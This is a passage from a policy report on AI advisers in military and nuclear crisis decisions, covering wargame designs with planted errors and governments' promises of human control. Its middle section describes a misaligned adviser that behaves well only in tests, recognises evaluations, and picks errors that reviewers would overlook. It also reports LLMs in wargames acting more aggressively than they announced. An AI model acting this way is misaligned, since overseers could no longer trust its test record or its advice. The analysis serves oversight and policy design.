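6. The organisers reveal any planted error and ask the players how they reached their decision.

Only half of the teams record a first judgement because writing one down may change what people do next. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 572 people took part in decisions about how much of a £97 prize to give to charity. Only those who discussed the decision with an AI or another person stated a preference beforehand. Any difference between them and the people without advice could therefore come partly from stating a preference. Choosing at random which teams record a first judgement separates the effect of recording it from the effect of the advice.

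The observers should record the leader's choice, whether the team found the false report, and whether it considered an option that the adviser had not suggested. Panda and Reddie suggest that, in the discussion afterwards, AI could help analysts search the transcripts for moments when players' stated reasons differed from their decisions.

Forty-two teams in each of the three groups, or 126 teams and 630 people in total, would be enough to detect a large difference between sound and flawed advice. Recruiting that many is ambitious but feasible, since researchers have recruited more than 100 groups for a crisis wargame before by repeating it at universities, military colleges and other sites.

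Further groups could receive the same papers under a human analyst's name, as Horowitz and Kahn did by changing only the stated source of their advice. This would show whether officials treat AI advice differently or are just as easily misled by people. It would be expensive, because organisers would need about 80 teams in each of the four groups that receive advice, even if the gap between sound and flawed advice differed by 30 percentage points between AI and human advisers.

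Even this experiment would not show that serious failures are rare. If all 42 teams with flawed advice caught the error, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 7 per cent.

### Whether people would behave the same way in a real crisis

Players know that no one will die, and Tao gives reasons why this could bias the results in either direction. Real leaders might be more vigilant because so much depends on the decision, and more reluctant than ordinary people to use nuclear weapons. But they would also be under more stress and dealing with far more than 25 indicators. They might also have had months of good experience with the adviser, whereas the participants had only four crises.

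Another bias has a clearer direction. League and Dawson point out that games push players towards action in a way reality does not. People who have given up a day for a crisis exercise expect a crisis, and designers usually provide one. The "95 per cent accurate" warning system described earlier was right in only 28 per cent of its warnings, because few build-ups end in an attack. If half of the build-ups in a government's exercises ended in an attack, 95 per cent of the system's warnings in those exercises would be right. Officials who trained on them would learn to trust the system far too much.

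The remedy is to hold many exercises in which nothing happens. These are closer to a warning staff's usual work, though officials may find them dull and ministers may resent paying for them.

Comparisons between teams probably carry over from exercises to real crises better than absolute figures do. If teams in an exercise catch twice as many errors when they can see the original reports as when they see only summaries, access to the reports will probably help in a real crisis too, even if both groups do worse. A government could also check whether exercise results predict how the same officials handle smaller real decisions, such as whether to evacuate an embassy. Those decisions are more common than wars, and lives depend on them.

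### An adviser that behaves well only in tests

The discussion so far has covered only unintended mistakes by the adviser. A misaligned adviser, whose advice serves aims other than those of the people it advises, creates a different problem because it could perform well in every exercise and still give bad advice in a real crisis.

An AI adviser can forecast accurately in exercises and mislead officials in a crisis without planning to deceive them. Suppose training has taught it to seek officials' approval. In exercises, officials approve of accurate forecasts, so it forecasts accurately. In a real crisis, an angry prime minister may approve of being told that a strike will work, so the adviser may say so even if the strike is likely to fail. It seeks approval in both cases, but the exercises don't reveal this because seeking approval there produces the accurate forecasts the government wants.

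An AI adviser might also distinguish exercises from real crises and act differently in each. AI laboratories and outside evaluators reported in late 2026 that some recent models show signs of recognising tests. This weakens the assumption that a model's behaviour in a test is a fair sample of its behaviour outside it. Recognising a test is not evidence of bad intentions, since a model may notice that a scenario is artificial, as any reader would with a war between Green State and Purple State, the countries in the CSIS games.

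More realistic exercises help only up to a point. If no adviser could tell an exercise from a real crisis, it might also fool the people who control the weapons. The test scenario that appeared on NORAD's display in 1979 showed this danger.

The value of a good record depends on how likely a misaligned adviser would be to achieve it too. Suppose a government initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its adviser is misaligned, and that a well-aligned adviser would have a 90 per cent chance of passing all its exercises.

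| Chance that a misaligned adviser would pass | Chance that an adviser that has passed is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 100% | 11% |

If misaligned advisers usually fail the exercises, passing is reassuring. If they pass as often as good ones, the government learns nothing about the adviser's aims from a pass. If they pass more often, because they try harder in tests, a perfect record is slight evidence against the adviser. The starting figure of 10 per cent is invented, and good evidence from the adviser's training, which the exercises could not supply, could justify a much lower one.

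The 3/n rule fails for the same reason, because it applies only if the real crisis resembles the trials. If the adviser behaves differently in real crises, none of the exercises it has passed count as relevant trials. Passing them would still show that it is competent, and failing one would still count against it.

Claude Sonnet 4's conduct in Payne's games changed with the stakes. At low levels of escalation, it did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. At middle levels, its action was more aggressive than its announcement 70 per cent of the time, and at high levels 60 per cent. Its opponents did not adjust, although the pattern was visible in their record of earlier turns. In two other games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's history of restraint shortly before GPT-5.2 defeated it with a nuclear attack. These games show how a record from calm periods can mislead someone about behaviour in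 a crisis. They do not show that the models would deceive a government they were advising, because the models were playing rival leaders in a game that allowed bluffing.

Misalignment also changes what staff can infer from their own tests. If officials catch 16 of 20 planted errors, they might expect to catch about 80 per cent of the adviser's unintentional errors. A misaligned adviser that could predict what its readers would overlook could choose errors like the four they missed.

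### What independent sources can repair

Other sources of judgement help because their value doesn't depend on the adviser's record. If the adviser reports that field hospitals are moving towards the border, an analyst with the satellite images can check this, whatever the adviser's aims are. If two teams of analysts would each miss a false report 30 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both would miss it 9 per cent of the time. But if both rely on the same intercepted message, and the neighbour staged it, the second team may add nothing.

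A second AI is a weaker check than a second team of people with their own sources. Tao also ran the nuclear experiment on two language models, ten times for each version. Without AI advice, neither model struck first in the fifth crisis. With a false warning from a previously reliable AI, GPT-3.5 struck in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Tao recommends running differently trained AI advisers in parallel and not showing one the output of another. This is still sensible, although newer models may be harder to mislead. Even then, models trained on the same books on nuclear strategy may share a bias toward threats over concessions, and a leader could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

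Independent analysts can establish where brigades are, but not whether mobilising will deter a neighbouring state or provoke it. In a missile alert, they may only have time to compare sensor readings. They can also become less independent if they read the AI adviser's briefings and start to look for the same signs. A government that has cut its analysts because the adviser was reliable may have nobody left to check the advice.

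A leader must also choose whom to believe when the sources disagree. If the AI adviser has been right for a year and the analyst who objects was wrong last month, a leader who compares their records will side with the adviser. That is reasonable if the adviser's errors are honest, but a misaligned adviser would need the leader to make the same choice.

A government can settle part of this question in advance by deciding how far to rely on an adviser with a good record. It could let the adviser's unconfirmed warning justify reversible steps, such as recalling staff or moving air defences, but require people to confirm the main facts from other sources before a strike. This rule would sometimes delay a justified response, and an attack might succeed as a result. It would also give the neighbour a reason to interfere with those other sources. But it would protect the government against both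 a misaligned adviser and an honest but mistaken one, without anyone having to know which it has.

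## What governments have promised about human control of strategic decisions

Governments' public promises are much less specific than a rule about confirming facts before a strike. Most are one sentence long, and nearly all concern only nuclear weapons.

### The nuclear promises

Britain promised in its June 2022 defence AI strategy that, whatever AI it used in its strategic systems, it would ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects this and similar statements by other nuclear powers.

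That August, Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using these weapons. In October, the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review, which set out American nuclear policy, made a similar promise about a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. A human would stay "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" them.

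The United States then tried to include similar wording in a 2023 political declaration on military AI, but dropped it. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, explain that officials from countries without nuclear weapons had objected because they feared that a promise of human control might make human decisions to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. The wording returned in the Blueprint for Action, a document from a 2024 summit in Seoul. Sixty-three countries support the Blueprint, including Pakistan but not China or India, according to Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*.

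In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published that sentence. A year later, a Chinese white paper on arms control called for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control. Saalman points out that China had returned to broader wording that does not explicitly mention nuclear weapons.

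The US Congress made a narrower promise in its defence law for the 2025 fiscal year. Under that law, carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons should still require "positive human actions", whatever AI the armed forces use. The principle does not cover the information behind the decision, so an AI adviser could supply everything the president knew about an attack, and the government would still comply as long as people carried out the order.

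In December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly urged nuclear powers to publish doctrines under which command systems that include AI stay under human control and oversight, and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons" (resolution 80/23, quoted in Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). General Assembly resolutions do not bind states. A separate resolution, 80/58, led to informal exchanges on military AI, which Kimball describes as inconclusive.

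India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". In May the Trump administration's report to the NPT review conference repeated most of the promise the United States had made in 2022. Russia reported to the same conference that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders. The conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome.

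### Russia's objection to "meaningful"

Pakistan has said that it supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In a December 2024 submission to the United Nations, Russia called human control over weapons that use AI an important constraint, and said that the person who decides to use force is responsible for that decision. But it opposed using the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because the term lacks a clear definition in international law. It made the same objection to "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and to "explainability".

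As Russia says, no treaty defines these terms, but states often define a term in the agreement that uses it, so the lack of a definition is a reason to negotiate one. Russia also uses the phrase "a decisive role" about itself, though international law does not define that either. Similar objections still helped to remove "explainable" and related words from the September report of the weapons talks in Geneva.

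Russian support for human control may also depend on the state of the technology. Su and colleagues quote the commander of Russia's strategic missile forces, who said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He said this was because the military had not yet fully studied the AI it was introducing for routine work, so his view might change once it has.

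### What Washington and Beijing said after Shenzhen

During a visit to the White House in September 2026, Xi called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list of results from the visit. The two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. The list contains no promise about human control.

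Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no agreement on military decisions. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to ensure that "AI always remains under human control", which is one leader's proposal about AI in general. Voice of America reported that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed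 to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The Shenzhen understanding is therefore weaker in form than the 2024 statement, for which both governments published the same sentence. But Bessent's version covers more, because it applies to any major military operation. That could include a conventional strike on a neighbour's brigades, which none of the nuclear promises would cover. Much would depend on what counts as "major" and "involved", since a person who only transmits an order is involved in it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the understanding in writing.

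On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a wider proposal, calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Independent checks and disclosure of incidents would be useful for AI systems that advise militaries, if governments agreed to apply the compact to them.

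### Comparing the promises with the four criteria

The table compares the wording of each promise with the four criteria for meaningful human control. It leaves out the Manchester Compact, which is still a proposal.

| Promise | Understanding | Time | Ability to intervene | Accountability | Does it reach advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | No | No | Implied by "control" | Partly, since the control is "political" | Not stated |
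| Britain, France and the United States, August 2022 | No | No | Implied by "control" | No | Yes, through "informing" |
| US policy, 2022 and 2026 | No | No | Implied by "in the loop" | No | Yes, through "informing" |
| US law, fiscal year 2025 | No | No | Implied, since people must act | No | No, only carrying out the decision |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | No | No | Implied by "control" | No | No, only the decision |
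| China, 2025 | No | No | Implied by "control" | Yes, "ultimate responsibility" | No, only weapons systems |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | No | No | Implied by "control and oversight" | No | Possibly, if command systems include warning and advice |
| India, 2026 | No | No | Implied by "control" | No | No, only decisions |
| Russia, 2026 | Partly, through "judgement" | No | Implied by "decisive role" | Partly, through leaders' oversight | Unclear |
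| Shenzhen, American account | No | No | Weakly, since humans are "involved" | No | Unclear |

None of the promises mentions time, although it may be the hardest criterion to meet. During the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues report that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. A human could have been in the loop throughout without being able to check anything.

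None of the promises includes a measure of human control either. They set no minimum time for review, no test that officials must pass and no share of deliberately planted errors that staff must catch. If a president approved a nuclear strike ten seconds after reading an AI adviser's recommendation, the government could plausibly claim to have kept every promise.

Most of the promises also don't apply to a prime minister deciding whether to mobilise an army. The United States deliberately treats nuclear and conventional weapons differently. Saalman notes that it promises human control over nuclear decisions but only human judgement over the use of conventional weapons. This distinction is hard to apply to a missile that can carry either kind of warhead.

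### How far "informing" reaches

The word "informing" in the American promise could cover most of what an AI adviser does, since warnings, assessments, forecasts and lists of options all inform the president's decision.

Keeping a human "in the loop" can mean, on a strict reading, that a person must check the work at every step that could change the president's mind or, on a loose one, only that an officer must read the AI's assessment aloud. The official American definition of the phrase does not settle which reading applies, because it was written for weapons. It requires a human operator to select specific targets and authorise attacks on them, and an analyst who summarises a warning does neither.

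"Critical" is just as hard to apply. Suppose an AI adviser reads 400 reports and leaves out the one showing that a supposed missile launch was a space rocket. The omission is critical because the president would have decided differently after seeing that report. But nobody can know this in advance without reading what the adviser left out. A government that took the promise seriously would therefore have to treat every selection of reports as critical and have people check it.

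The Trump administration's version dropped the words "all actions critical to" and promised a human in the loop for "informing and executing the President's decisions". The new wording could be broader, since it no longer excludes actions that someone considers not critical, or narrower, since one person at one point in the process might now be enough to satisfy it.

Kimball quotes the commander of American nuclear forces, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "integral" to the command's mission and helped it analyse and interpret vast streams of data. Two months later, the administration renewed its promise of human control. That promise is consistent with the commander's statement only if people do more than pass on the software's output.

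According to Su and colleagues, states have not fully explained which actions "critical to informing" a decision must stay under human control. India has published a division of roles that is a useful starting point. Its political council alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, while an executive council provides information for the decision. India could say whether its promise of human control covers the executive council as well as the political one.

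### Why rivals cannot check one another

Arms control has worked best with things that one side can count from a distance. Kimball estimates that Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800 launchers for long-range nuclear weapons, and argues that rivals could verify a freeze on that number with their own satellites and other intelligence. Satellites cannot detect an AI adviser or show whether a president has thought about its advice.

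Inspections would not help much. A government could show inspectors a command post where analysts check every warning, then turn off the checks after the inspectors leave. It could also replace the model in minutes. Inspectors would need to see the system's software, data and connections to be confident of what it does, but a rival with that knowledge could work out how to deceive or attack it.

Governments also use the same terms to mean different things. Su and colleagues explain that in China, "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to software for technical systems, while the American term includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning and decision-making. A promise to keep such systems under human control could cover an AI adviser in the United States but not in China.

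A government's willingness to make a promise also does not show that it will keep it. A one-sentence pledge is easy to make and a breach would probably stay secret, so a government that intended to automate its warnings would have little reason not to sign. Even an honest government may later cut its own checks because it fears that a rival's AI is faster, and each side's secrecy makes this fear harder to dispel.

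### What a government could show

A government can still disclose how its people are supposed to use an AI adviser without disclosing how the adviser works.

| What it could show | What a rival would learn | What could stay secret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | Which steps people must carry out, and what they must confirm before a strike | Sensors, models, data and response times | The government may not follow it |
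| Exercise rules | How often staff practise without the adviser, and whether testers plant errors | Scenarios, results and the errors themselves | The exercises may be for show |
| Records for domestic review | Which facts officials must record, who reviews them and how often | The records | The reviewers may not be independent |

Doctrine is the easiest place to start, and the General Assembly has already asked for it. A useful doctrine would be specific enough for someone to notice a breach. "Humans remain in control" is too vague for that. A better rule would be that two officials who have not used the AI adviser must confirm an attack from separate sensors, because a defector, a leak or a later inquiry could reveal that this had not been followed.

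Exercise rules would be more convincing if foreign observers could watch some of the exercises. A government could invite them to one that uses a fictional country, invented data and a commercially available model. They would see whether officials question the model's advice and whether anyone works from the original reports, but would learn nothing about the real command system. Because the staff would know they were being watched, the exercise would show only that they can check advice, and not whether they usually do.

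Records made for domestic accountability could also help a little between states. When a government makes a record, it can publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that anyone with the file can calculate but that reveals nothing useful about the contents of a long and detailed record. If the government later releases the record to explain a mistaken strike, its neighbour can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has altered the file. The fingerprint cannot show that the original record was true or complete. Rivals will also give more weight to reviewers whom the leader cannot dismiss, which puts governments without such reviewers at a disadvantage.

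Governments could also agree on conduct during a crisis, which is easier to observe than software. Su and colleagues suggest building on two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, one from 1972 on incidents at sea and one from 1989 on dangerous military activities. The channel for AI incidents that China and the United States agreed to create in September could serve a similar purpose if each side used it to report serious false warnings. Kimball proposes that nuclear powers report regularly to a standing group of experts on how they use AI in command systems and what they have done to reduce the risks.

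### Whether a vague promise is worth having

Because the promises are vague, governments that agree on little else have been able to make similar ones. All five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises have now endorsed human control in some form, as have India and Pakistan. A more demanding text might have attracted only the countries that needed it least. The promises also give officials a reason to refuse a contractor or a general who proposes to automate a launch. The American promise has survived a change of president, although the new administration has otherwise opposed restrictions on AI. This suggests that the promise has some support inside the government.

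Critics think the promises may do harm. Su and colleagues cite experts who say that such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and rules to enforce them. A parliament told that humans are in control may not ask how long those humans have to decide or who chose their options. Kimball calls the principle of a human in the loop necessary but clearly insufficient.

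Both sides have a point, because there are two different dangers. The promises are worth having against a machine that launches missiles by itself, since a breach would at least be clear. Su and colleagues report that no state is thought to operate an autonomous nuclear weapon yet, so governments would also give up little by accepting a ban. But the promises do almost nothing about a leader who approves whatever the AI adviser recommends, and they may make that problem harder to see.

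Governments could extend these promises to AI advice by adding one sentence: "We will not start or escalate a war on the assessment of an AI system unless named officials have confirmed its main facts from sources the system did not select." The officials would need some understanding and some time to do this, and they would be answerable for it. Other countries could not verify that a government was keeping the promise, though its own parliament could ask for the officials' names. A government facing a missile attack might also refuse to be bound by it.
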